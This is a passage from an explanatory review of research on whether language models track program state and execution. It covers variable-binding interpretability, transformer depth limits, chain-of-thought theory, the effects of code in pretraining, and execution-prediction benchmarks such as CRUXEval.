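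A comparable test for Karel would change the robot's position in the activations and check whether the model's next operation suits the new position. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on models that solve a puzzle cube. The researchers replaced the cube's state in the activations with another state that shared no good next move with it, then checked whether the model now preferred a good move for the new state. This worked more often in models explicitly trained to represent the cube's state than in models trained only on moves.

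## How a small transformer follows a chain of assignments

The Karel experiments left open whether the model used its record of the robot when it wrote programs. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, addressed the same question for variables. They trained a small transformer to read a program and output the value of one variable, then changed activations inside the model to see which ones the answer depended on. The programs contain no arithmetic, loops or branches. They are hard because one variable may take its value from another, which takes its own from a third, so the model has to follow the chain back to a number.

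### Sixteen assignments and a question

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the last asks for the value of one letter. In one program, the lines that matter are these:

`b = 8`
`q = b`
`z = q`
`#z:`

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three assignments, or "hops". The programs are split equally among those that require one, two, three and four hops. The other lines are distractors, which form separate chains or branch off from the chain that leads to the answer. In early trials with simpler programs, models learned shortcuts, such as picking the number at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made their generator favour long chains so strongly that a program usually has several.

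The model was trained only on text from 450,000 of 500,000 generated programs, with each character as a token. It had 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, with eight attention heads in each layer. An attention head is an operation that draws information from earlier tokens. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each has its own learned way of selecting those tokens.

The model was trained with ordinary next-token prediction, but every training text was a program followed by its answer. The loss covered every token, not only the answer, which by a simple count is one token in 68. Many of the other tokens are letters and digits that the generator picked at random, so no model can predict them well.

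### From guessing to following the chain

For the first 800 training steps, the model got about 12% of the answers right, little better than picking one of ten digits at random. It had learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for a long time. In this phase the model mostly answered with the digit on the first line, or the digit on the second line if there was one. This often worked because long chains tend to start early in the program. The model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line and about 65% of the time when it was on the second.

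A second jump followed, and by the end of training the model answered more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly, whatever the length of the chain. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues withheld a tenth of the possible letter-digit pairings from training. The model did about as well on those pairings as on the rest, so it had not simply memorised which letters go with which digits.

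The Karel model also began to write correct programs late in its training. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose an explanation for such delays. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens add up to one, and the signal that training sends to the score behind each weight is proportional to the weight itself. Suppose that a head has learned to attend almost entirely to an equals sign. The weight on the token it ought to use is then roughly

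e^−(score of the equals sign − score of the useful token)

If the useful token's score is 5 lower than the other token's, its weight is about 0.7%, so training hardly changes its score. In a small transformer trained on assignments and sums, Zhao and Du found that the training signal for variable names stayed weak while the loss was still high, then rose sharply once attention moved away from punctuation. Their theory rests on simplifying assumptions, including that common surface patterns affect the loss much more steeply than variables do. The theory fits the three phases, but that fit does not yet directly test why this particular model was slow.

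### Swapping activations between two runs

To find out how the trained model reached its answers, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. They took two versions of a program that differ only in the digit at the root of the chain, say `b = 8` and `b = 3`. They ran the model on the second version and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the first version, replacing the vector at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, that vector was carrying the value towards the answer. If the answer is still 8, perhaps the value had not yet arrived there or had already moved on. Repeating this for every layer and token maps the value's route.

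In the example, the swaps that mattered were at the steps of the chain: the digit 8, the `b` in `q = b`, the `q` in `z = q`, and the final `z` and colon. Swaps in the distractor lines did not matter. The researchers then replaced the outputs of single attention heads. One head in layer 6, with a smaller contribution from one in layer 7, carried the digit over the first hop. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handled the second and third hops, and three in layer 11 moved the value to the colon, where the model produces its answer. The head in layer 8 contributed to both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each position in the chain.

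The vectors also seem to represent names and values separately. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions in the activations that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions changed the value as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions changed the name 87% of the time. This resembles a computer's memory, in which an address leads to a stored value.

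The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In programs with four hops, the swaps had no effect after the second assignment, so the researchers could not follow the value to the end of the chain.

Probes alone would have been misleading. When Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the values of all the variables at the end of each line, the best probe recovered 31% of the assigned values and only 9% of complete states. The model apparently doesn't keep a full table of variables in one place, or at least not one that a linear probe can read. The swaps suggest that it instead stores each value near the line that assigned it.

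The finished model also kept the early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the model still sends that digit straight to the colon in its first layers, and swapping the vector there changed the answer more than 80% of the time. When the answer is on another line, the general mechanism overrides the shortcut. Test programs of the usual length don't reveal that the model still uses the shortcut, because it works on them. But when the researchers varied the length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy on first-line answers dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while accuracy on other answers stayed high.

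The model also followed chains of up to 13 hops, provided that the answer was not on the first two lines. It cannot be moving the value one hop per layer, because it has only 12 layers and the heads that handle the hops are in four of them. Wu and colleagues did not trace these longer chains, but the model might be using a method called pointer doubling. Each line starts with a reference to the line one hop back. In each round, every line replaces its reference, at the same time, with the one held by the line it points to. The references reach two hops back after one round, four after two, eight after three and sixteen after four, which would be enough for any chain in the test.

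### Why the number of layers matters

Within a single pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A longer text gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel, but no more layers. The model's depth therefore limits how many calculations it can do in sequence, with each depending on the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that turn bits into other bits, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a fixed number of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of that length. The version used here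 also requires a simple procedure that can write out the circuit for any given length.

They proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in TC0, as long as the number of bits in each of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Under this limit, doubling the length of the text adds at most a constant number of bits to each number. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought still place them in TC0.

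Some problems that look sequential are in TC0. If a text describes someone flipping a light switch many times, a reader can work out whether the light is on by counting the flips, and the order doesn't matter. Rearranging objects is harder. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a Python list whose items are swapped repeatedly by lines like this one:

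`x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`

Here the order of the swaps matters. A computer can easily do the task by updating the list after each line, but nobody knows how to find the final order of five objects with a circuit of fixed depth. The best method known combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds one round.

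Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC1, because any other problem in NC1 can be translated into it. Circuits in this class may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass, so none can run every Python program. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. A fixed depth is enough to track three objects.

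The theorem concerns perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length, but real programs are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate the depth needed for processes with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five objects with their 120 orders. They find that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000, so every four extra layers double the length. The calculation shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training will find them. In their experiments, however, the depth at which training succeeded closely matched the theory.

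In practice, then, a large model has enough layers to track a simple process over a long text. General programs are harder to track because they can store numbers and lists of any size and have no fixed set of states. Theorists don't expect a depth that grows this slowly to be enough for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

### What writing out the steps changes

With a chain of thought, each pass through the layers can build on the results of earlier ones. In the swapping problem, the model could write down the order of the five objects after every swap, so each new line would require working out only one more swap.

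Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained transformers on several tasks with and without written steps. When the task was to rearrange objects, square a number repeatedly or evaluate a circuit, models that answered at once needed many layers or failed altogether, while models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers.

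How much the model writes also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared the number of written steps with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Any process with a fixed number of states, including the five objects |
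| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof for the last two rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, so imitating t steps takes about t tokens. To read a given place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look back to the last step that wrote there.

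These constructions assume an idealised form of attention that splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. They also assume small changes to other parts of the standard design, but the limits in the first two rows don't depend on those changes. Li, Liu and colleagues assume numbers of constant precision, as in real hardware, but let the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. Both proofs show only that a transformer could have parameters that perform the task.

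This may not explain every benefit of a chain of thought. Written steps more than doubled Llama 3.3 70B's score on Thimmaiah and colleagues' short programs, but the model has 80 layers, and the theorems don't rule out that a model this deep could answer at once. Zhao and Du suggest that written steps also help during training, because each intermediate value becomes a token to predict. The model then gets a direct signal about every step and doesn't have to learn them all from the final answer.

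### A patchwork of shortcuts

Even so, large models might not compute anything systematically, and might instead have learned many rules of thumb that happen to give the right answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found good evidence for this in simple arithmetic. They studied how four pretrained models, mainly Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations to identify the parts of the model responsible, and then identified the individual neurons that contributed most. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

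Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers being subtracted falls in a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined effect makes it the most likely answer. The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following rules of this kind. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if its activity overlapped with a rule by more than 60%, and the researchers had drawn up the list of rules by looking at the neurons. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model subtracts digit by digit.

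But the study concerns a single operation on two numbers, and running a program also requires passing results from one operation to the next. A model could do each sum with a collection of separate rules and still pass the results along correctly. Wu and colleagues' programs only require passing values along, with no calculation, and the model's general mechanism worked on chains three times as long as any in its training data.

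A patchwork can also be hard to detect. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking one prediction at a time is not enough. For example, two street corners may both allow a left turn, while only one allows a left turn followed by a right. A model that confuses the two corners will look competent if researchers check only its next turn. The paper therefore proposes tests that compare longer continuations. A model should accept the same onward journeys after two routes to the same corner, and it should distinguish journeys that only one corner allows after routes to different corners. Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to models of taxi rides in New York and reconstructed the street map that each model implied. The maps were much less coherent than the models' predictions had suggested.

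The programs `b = 8; q = b` and `q = 8; b = q` leave both variables with the same values, so a model that tracks values should treat any later lines the same way after either one. Wu and colleagues' model partly fails a related test because it uses a shortcut based on the first line, which extra distractor lines disrupt even though they don't change the answer.

Some shortcuts are exact. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed that, for processes with a fixed number of states, a few parallel layers can give the same result as a long series of updates, and that training often finds such solutions. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these solutions in language models that they trained further on a million sequences, each consisting of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of these experiments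 started from Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on general text.

Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, layer by layer, as in the theory. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then narrowed down the rest in a similar way. None showed signs of updating the order one step at a time. Even the order of the training data could determine which method a model learned. Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly, with the odd-or-even models usually failing sooner. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses a similar task, written as Python assignments, to test a model trained on execution traces.

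Combining steps in pairs is a valid way to compute the result, though a computer running the code would do it differently. Larger models without such training seem to do something cruder. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and asked what one box contained. Their main results are for CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on code, with additional results for Llama 3.1 70B.

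At the end of the question, probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for the location of each object, whichever box the question was about, were right less than 30% of the time. The researchers also found no sign that the model processed the changes one by one in successive layers. It appears to gather all the relevant instructions at once, only when it reaches the question.

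The models handle a removal by marking the object as something not to mention, but they don't tie the mark to a particular box. Removing an apple from one box could therefore wrongly keep them from mentioning an apple in another. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new kinds of errors, confirmed them in the models' answers, and corrected some by cancelling the mark. The models are older and the task is in English, so newer models may do better on code. But the study shows that a model can answer many questions about a changing state without keeping that state up to date.

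In real software, even a model able to update the state step by step would often lack the information to do so. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that a program may branch on a random number or on another service's reply, and that its text does not show which branch it took. After such a branch, a model can at most track the possible states and their probabilities.

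## What models gain from source code they never see run

Jin and Rinard's robot programs came with their inputs and outputs, and every program in Wu, Geiger and Millière's variable-binding experiment ended with its answer. Most source code includes neither its inputs nor its results. Training on such code clearly helps a model write programs, but it is less clear whether the model also gets better at working out what programs do, or at other tasks that involve following steps.

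To study what models learn from source code without seeing it run, some researchers train a model on the text of particular programs and then ask it what those programs return. Others vary the share of code in pretraining and test the model on tasks outside programming.

### Running a program from memory

*Programming by Backprop*, first released in 2025, takes the first approach. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how each parameter should change after an error. The study asks whether developers can "program" a model by training it on source code, so that it can later run the program on new inputs. One of its arithmetic programs is:

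`def Blaankle(x): t0 = x + x; t1 = 1 * abs(t0); return t1`

Given −4, the program Blaankle adds −4 to itself, takes the absolute value of −8 and returns 8. The training data includes the program's code but none of its results. The test problem refers to the program without showing the code, so the model has to recall the code from its parameters and then execute it.

The model can't be expected to do this without preparation, so the researchers divide the programs into two groups. The model sees the first group's source code with inputs and correct outputs. It sees only the source code of the second group, and is tested on those programs. In the "proactive" version, the model practises running the first group before it reads the second. The "retroactive" version reverses the order.

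In the 2025 version, the researchers mainly fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. When they wrote out a chain of thought, all three could run some of the arithmetic programs they had not practised, and the larger models did better. When they had to answer at once, the smallest model could do almost nothing, and the other two lost accuracy faster as programs grew longer than they did with a chain of thought. This fits the fact that a fixed number of layers limits sequential calculation. Size also made up for a lack of examples, as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 different functions did about as well on unpractised programs as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 800.

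A chain of thought also makes the result easier to explain. A model that has memorised the text of Blaankle can write out the definition and work through it like any program in its prompt. Correct answers without written steps are stronger evidence that the training changed what the model can compute internally. The most demanding test used functions that call two other functions, each of which the model had learned separately. Without written steps, the Llama models failed this test and OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes succeeded, though the researchers couldn't rule out that OpenAI's service performed extra hidden computation.

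The programming exercises from the website LeetCode required a different control because the models had probably seen them in pretraining. The researchers used 500 programs with inputs and outputs and 100 without. Training on the 500 made Llama 3.1 8B much better at the other 100 before it had trained on their source code. Training on that code then raised accuracy further. Only this second increase can be due to the code, and part of it may have come from reinforcing what the model retained from pretraining.

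Experiments with ciphers give the clearest evidence that a model can apply a rule it has only read. The researchers invented names for ciphers that encrypt a message by shifting its letters along the alphabet. They trained GPT-4o on LeetCode programs and then on the ciphers' source code alone. Its accuracy was zero before this training, and afterwards it could encrypt text reasonably well. For comparison, they trained GPT-4o on worked encryptions in which most shifts were close to 13, the most common shift on the web. The model trained on code was about equally accurate across shifts, while the accuracy of the model trained on examples varied much more. The model trained on examples had a higher peak accuracy, however, so plentiful examples still worked better than the code.

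How the researchers presented the code also mattered. They had to repeat each program with different wording around it, though the program could stay the same. When they mixed both groups of programs in one training stage, the model needed more repetitions to reach similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model gained little from source code it read before learning how code relates to results.

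They also replaced the code with prose. They described Blaankle, for example, as doubling a value and returning the absolute value of the result. Llama 3.1 8B learned much less from such descriptions than from code for the same calculations. Code may be easier to learn from because it puts each step on its own line and names each intermediate value. Llama may also have learned more from code because its developers had already trained it heavily on code. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

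In the retroactive version, the method of practice made a large difference. The researchers compared fine-tuning on worked solutions with reinforcement learning, in which the model made six attempts at each problem and learned from their scores. They used 15 inputs per program for reinforcement learning and 90 for fine-tuning, so the model trained on 90 solutions per program either way. The 1-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning. A third method, which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, came in between. This suggests that learning from mistakes helps, and helps more when the mistakes are the model's own. The result covers only how a model learns to use programs it has already read, a small part of the debate about what reinforcement learning adds.

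These results depend on what the models already knew. They had learned in pretraining what a plus sign, `abs` and `return` do, and they could already do arithmetic. Fine-tuning added new definitions and practice in applying them. The researchers say explicitly that it did not give the models new reasoning abilities. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Bender and Koller's learner, which has to work out what Java means from Java alone.

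The 2025 version concluded that models develop "reusable algorithmic abstractions" from training on code, and offered this as an explanation of why code might improve reasoning in general. It also acknowledged that pretraining might work differently from fine-tuning. The revised version, presented at ICLR in 2026 under a new title, is more cautious. It says that procedures can be "noisily" programmed into models, and that models still follow instructions in a prompt more reliably than instructions from training. It also adds experiments in which models generate text from the rules of a formal grammar, and reports that one instruction can replace up to 100 examples of execution, although the cipher experiment shows that a large set of examples can still work better.

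### Why finished models are hard to compare

If models do learn procedures from code in pretraining, they might use them elsewhere. Keeping track of the ingredients in a recipe, for example, is a little like keeping track of the variables in a program. Researchers first looked for such transfer by comparing finished models, and noticed that GPT-3.5 could track changing objects in a story while GPT-3 apparently could not. They suspected that training on code explained the difference, but OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained either model, so many other changes could also explain it.

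*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) narrowed the comparison to pairs of open models, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama, in which the second model was made by training the first further on code. It tested them on a version of the seven-box task that Tang and colleagues later used, with up to 12 changes to the boxes' contents.

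Kim and colleagues counted questions about unchanged boxes separately, because a model can answer them by copying from the opening description. The original Llama 7B answered 98% of those questions correctly but only 4% of questions about boxes whose contents had changed.

Further training on code clearly improved how well Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek's 7B model did on boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma. Once a box had changed more than a couple of times, neither did better than guessing among the objects mentioned with that box, with or without the extra code training.

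The main weakness is that nobody trained a matching Llama 2 on the same amount of extra prose. Code Llama had 500 billion additional tokens of training and DeepSeek's code model had 2 trillion, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the code. Kim and colleagues also tested models with further training on mathematics and found little benefit. For instance, Llemma 34B, which its developers built from Code Llama 34B, scored 48% on changed boxes, compared with Code Llama's 45%. But Llemma's mathematical training came on top of code, so this doesn't show how the same amount of mathematics would have affected Llama 2.

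Kim and colleagues suggest that code helps because writing a program requires keeping track of variables. But Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B, one of the models that had clearly gained from code, seemed to gather the relevant changes only when it reached the question. So even if code caused the improvement, the model may have learned a better way to look up relevant sentences rather than a way to execute them.

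### Changing the share of code

A controlled experiment has to train models from scratch. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) did this in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, using transformers of about 374 million parameters. They trained five models, with different random initializations, on each mixture of English web text and public code.

Every such experiment faces a choice about what the code replaces. In Petty and colleagues' "competitive" setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens, so more code means less English. In their "additive" setting, English stays at 132 billion tokens and code comes on top. If *m* is the share of code, then

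total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

When code makes up 50% of the training data, the model trains on 264 billion tokens, twice as many as without code. To separate the effect of code from that of longer training, Petty and colleagues also trained English-only models on the same larger token totals.

They then fitted a straight line to accuracy on each task against the share of code. The changes below are the differences along those lines, in percentage points, as the share of code rises from 0 to 50%.

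| Task | Competitive | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Translating English into a logical notation, with unfamiliar sentence structures | +7 | +8 |
| One-digit arithmetic | +3 | +9 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6 | +20 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones, with unfamiliar combinations | −21 | −13 |
| Finding the meaning that several words share | −5 | −2 |
| General knowledge | −4 | −5 |

Comparison with English-only models confirms that code itself accounts for some of these changes. At 264 billion training tokens, the fitted lines give an accuracy on the logical notation of about 24% for models trained on half code and 15% for models trained only on English. On passive sentences, they give 64% for the half-code models and 82% for the English-only models. A shortage of English can't fully explain the lower accuracy on passive sentences, because the fitted lines also put the half-code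 models below models trained on the same 132 billion tokens of English and no code. For arithmetic, part of the larger gain in the additive setting may come from more training. In the competitive setting, the arithmetic gain peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data.

Petty and colleagues also used the BigBench collection of tasks to test whether code helps overall. They compared the slopes of their lines with those they got after randomly shuffling the code shares within each task. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes varied significantly more than the shuffled ones and their upper quarter was significantly higher, but the average was not significantly different. They say in their discussion that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. A safer conclusion is that code makes models better at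 some tasks and worse at others.

Around the same time, *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion, using models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found that overall performance was best when about 25% of the training data was code, and that a small amount of high-quality synthetic code helped more than large amounts of code from the web. It also found that the models' knowledge suffered badly when code exceeded three quarters of the data. These results became a standard argument for including code in general-purpose models, but the models tested are small by current standards.

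More recent experiments show losses more consistently than gains. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the share of code from 25% to 45% across nine mixtures. Billion-parameter models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday physical situations, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. Scores on three other question-answering tests rose with code, but the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.51. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual significance test, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

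### Code without the surrounding explanations

These experiments differ in what they count as code. Petty and colleagues left the comments in their source files and suspected that code paired with an explanation of its purpose might be especially useful. A model that improves after training on such files could be learning from the explanations.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to separate the two in a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. Their "code" category contains standalone functions and scripts, mostly from GitHub, without comments or instructions. A second category contains code mixed with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks. Some were trained with the standalone code and some without it, but all were trained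 on the mixed category.

Zhao and colleagues report that standalone code made the models much better at programming but lowered their overall performance on mathematical benchmarks by 14.38%. It had little effect on simple word problems and lowered scores more on harder ones. It also lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, where scores also fell in *The Magic Correlations*. They conclude that standalone code does not improve reasoning in general, and that mixtures of text with code or mathematics better explain the gains that earlier researchers found.

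The negative half of this conclusion has better support than the positive half. Because the mixed category stayed in both versions, comparing them can't show what it contributes. When the researchers removed code, they also kept the total number of tokens constant by adding more of everything else, including mathematics. If code makes up a share *c* of the corpus, removing it multiplies every other category by 1/(1 − *c*). Zhao and colleagues put the usual share at 10% to 30%, so a model without code would see between 11% and 43% more mathematics. Its better performance at mathematics is therefore unsurprising. The result shows that standalone code is a poor substitute for the rest of this corpus, but it doesn't show that code teaches nothing useful for mathematics.

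This also explains how Petty and colleagues could find that code improves arithmetic. They replaced general web text, which probably contains little worked mathematics, with code, and they tested multiplication and similar arithmetic rather than difficult problems.

Computing helps a model predict text mainly where somebody has written a result down, as in the `# prints 5` example. Zhao and colleagues removed some of those results when they stripped out comments, though assertions are executable and may have remained. Notebooks, which belong to the mixed category, often show what each piece of code printed. Standalone code is therefore closer than most training data to Bender and Koller's Java without outputs. If mixed data do help more, the reason could be either the explanations or the recorded results. Removing only one of them in an experiment could show which.

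Zhao and colleagues found a more direct way to improve models' performance in mathematics. They kept the amount of mathematical text constant but included more examples with an organised, multi-step structure. Performance on hard problems rose substantially, and performance on code fell by only about 1%. A plain-language summary of *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* describes these examples as making the reasoning visible, as step-by-step derivations do. The models gained most from text that shows intermediate steps, which ordinary source code leaves out. Execution traces show these steps for programs, and Meta trained its Code World Model on them.

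### Learned computation or learned format

Transfer from code could have at least two explanations. A model might learn to carry out procedures and apply that skill to English or mathematics. Or it might learn how formal, well-organised text is structured, which would help on tasks that call for similar text. The available experiments favour the second explanation but don't rule out the first.

Petty and colleagues found that training on code helped models with sentence tasks when the answer was in a logical notation and hurt when it was in English. Both tasks involved combining familiar parts in new ways, so a general skill at combining parts should have helped with both. The models had still learned more than neat notation, because more code made little difference to whether the parentheses in the logical answers balanced. The improvement came from putting the right words in the right roles,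 such as who ate and what was eaten. That is a real gain in handling structure, but it doesn't require anything like running a program, because no value changes.

Arithmetic looks more like computation, especially since code helped more with longer numbers. However, the questions were multiple choice. In one, the model has to multiply 68824 by 42716 and choose from five numbers, "banana" and "house". The last digits, 4 and 6, multiply to 24, so the answer must end in 4, which leaves two options. A rough estimate of 70,000 times 40,000, or 2.8 billion, then points to the right one, 2,939,885,984. A model could score well using the kind of partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, without carrying out the full multiplication.

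In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 instructions with answers in ten programming languages, then repeated the training with the code in those answers altered. Some alterations changed the layout, for example by removing all spaces and line breaks or turning the program into a flowchart. Others changed names, keywords or comments. In one version, `if char not in vowels` became `garply i not in baz`.

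Nearly all the changes lowered performance, and changes to structure did more harm than changes to words, especially on mathematics and code. But flowcharts and pseudocode, which keeps the order of steps but drops the exact syntax, often worked as well as real code on tasks other than writing programs. Numbered steps in ordinary prose generally worked worst, even though they described the same procedure. Programs with misleading comments remained surprisingly useful.

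The models therefore benefited from a compact layout that shows how the steps fit together, and they didn't need runnable code or sensible names. This agrees with the advantage of code over prose in *Programming by Backprop*. It is hard to explain if the models were learning mainly by working out what each program does, because prose steps should then have been nearly as useful.

Even so, the study doesn't directly test whether the models learned from the programs' meaning. Waheed and colleagues call changes to names, keywords and comments "semantic", but a program with renamed variables does what it did before. Removing line breaks and indentation changes a Python program's semantics far more, since the result usually won't run, yet they count this as a structural change. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade the models' programs instead of running them, so code that looks right but fails may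 have scored well.

A better test would keep the layout of the code and change what it computes. Researchers could swap plus with minus in half the training programs, as Thimmaiah and colleagues did in their prompts, and leave names and comments alone. They could include the altered programs' outputs in one version of the training data and omit them in another. If models trained on the altered programs did just as well on entity tracking and mathematics, the benefit of code would have to come from its form. If they did worse, and including the outputs widened the gap, that would be much better evidence that models learn something about execution from code and use it elsewhere.

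## How well large models predict what a program will do

Whatever code contributes in pretraining, researchers can test directly how well a finished model predicts a program's output. The best-known benchmark for this is CRUXEval, which Gu, Rozière and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of 800 machine-generated Python functions, 3 to 13 lines long, with one input each. Every question is an assertion with one side missing, like this example from the standard prompt:

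`def f(s): return s + "a"`
`assert f("x9j") == ??`

The function adds an "a" to the end of a string, so the answer is "x9ja".

Meta's researchers greatly improved a model's CRUXEval score by training it on execution traces, and the best models now answer about 99% of the questions correctly. But the questions have been public since 2024, so models may have seen them in training. A correct answer for one input is also weak evidence that a model could handle the same function with a different input.

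### Ten new inputs for each function

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, created new inputs for the old functions by altering each original input but keeping its type, so that a list remained a list. They then ran the functions to get the correct outputs. For 684 of the 800 functions, they obtained ten new inputs on which the function ran without an error.

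They report each model's average accuracy and also a stricter measure, the share of functions for which the model gets every new input right:

all-inputs score = functions with all ten outputs correct ÷ 684

A model that got nine out of ten inputs right on every function would have an average of 90% and an all-inputs score of zero. Spiess and colleagues argue that the all-inputs score better reflects understanding, because someone who understands a function can work out its result for any input.

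The table gives scores in percent for five of the 14 models tested. The last column gives scores with the variables renamed and the original inputs kept.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | All ten new inputs | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 66.1 |
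| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 | 33.8 | 11.8 | 34.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro did as well on the new inputs as on the old ones. It is very unlikely to have memorised the answers to 6,840 questions that the researchers had just generated, so this is good evidence that it can work out what short Python functions return.

GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points on the new inputs, apparently because it had trouble with particular functions and didn't just slip at random. It got all ten inputs right on 56% of functions, but would have done so on only about 10% if each answer had had an independent 79.6% chance of being right. On the functions where it made any mistake, it missed between four and five of the ten inputs on average.

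### Why GPT-5.2 did worse

GPT-5.2 also did much worse on the new inputs than GPT-5 Nano, an older and smaller model from the same company. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression may have made it less sensitive to small changes. That is speculative. A simpler possibility is that the two models wrote different amounts of reasoning before they answered, which is something developers can set. Spiess and colleagues left the three commercial models on their default settings, as many programmers do, and they don't report how much reasoning those defaults allowed.

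How much a model reasons can greatly affect its score. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same questions with high and minimum reasoning. It scored 75% with high reasoning and 25% with the minimum. If the default settings made GPT-5.2 answer almost at once while Nano and Gemini reasoned at length, the comparison was unfair, and about 80% would be a respectable score for GPT-5.2.

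However, GPT-5.2 got 99% of the original questions right, which memorised answers might explain but a lack of reasoning would not. The model's accuracy fell to between 76% and 80% whether the researchers changed the inputs, renamed the variables or rearranged the code. We would expect this if it could work out roughly that share of the answers and had memorised most of the rest, since any change to a question would make the memorised answer harder to retrieve.

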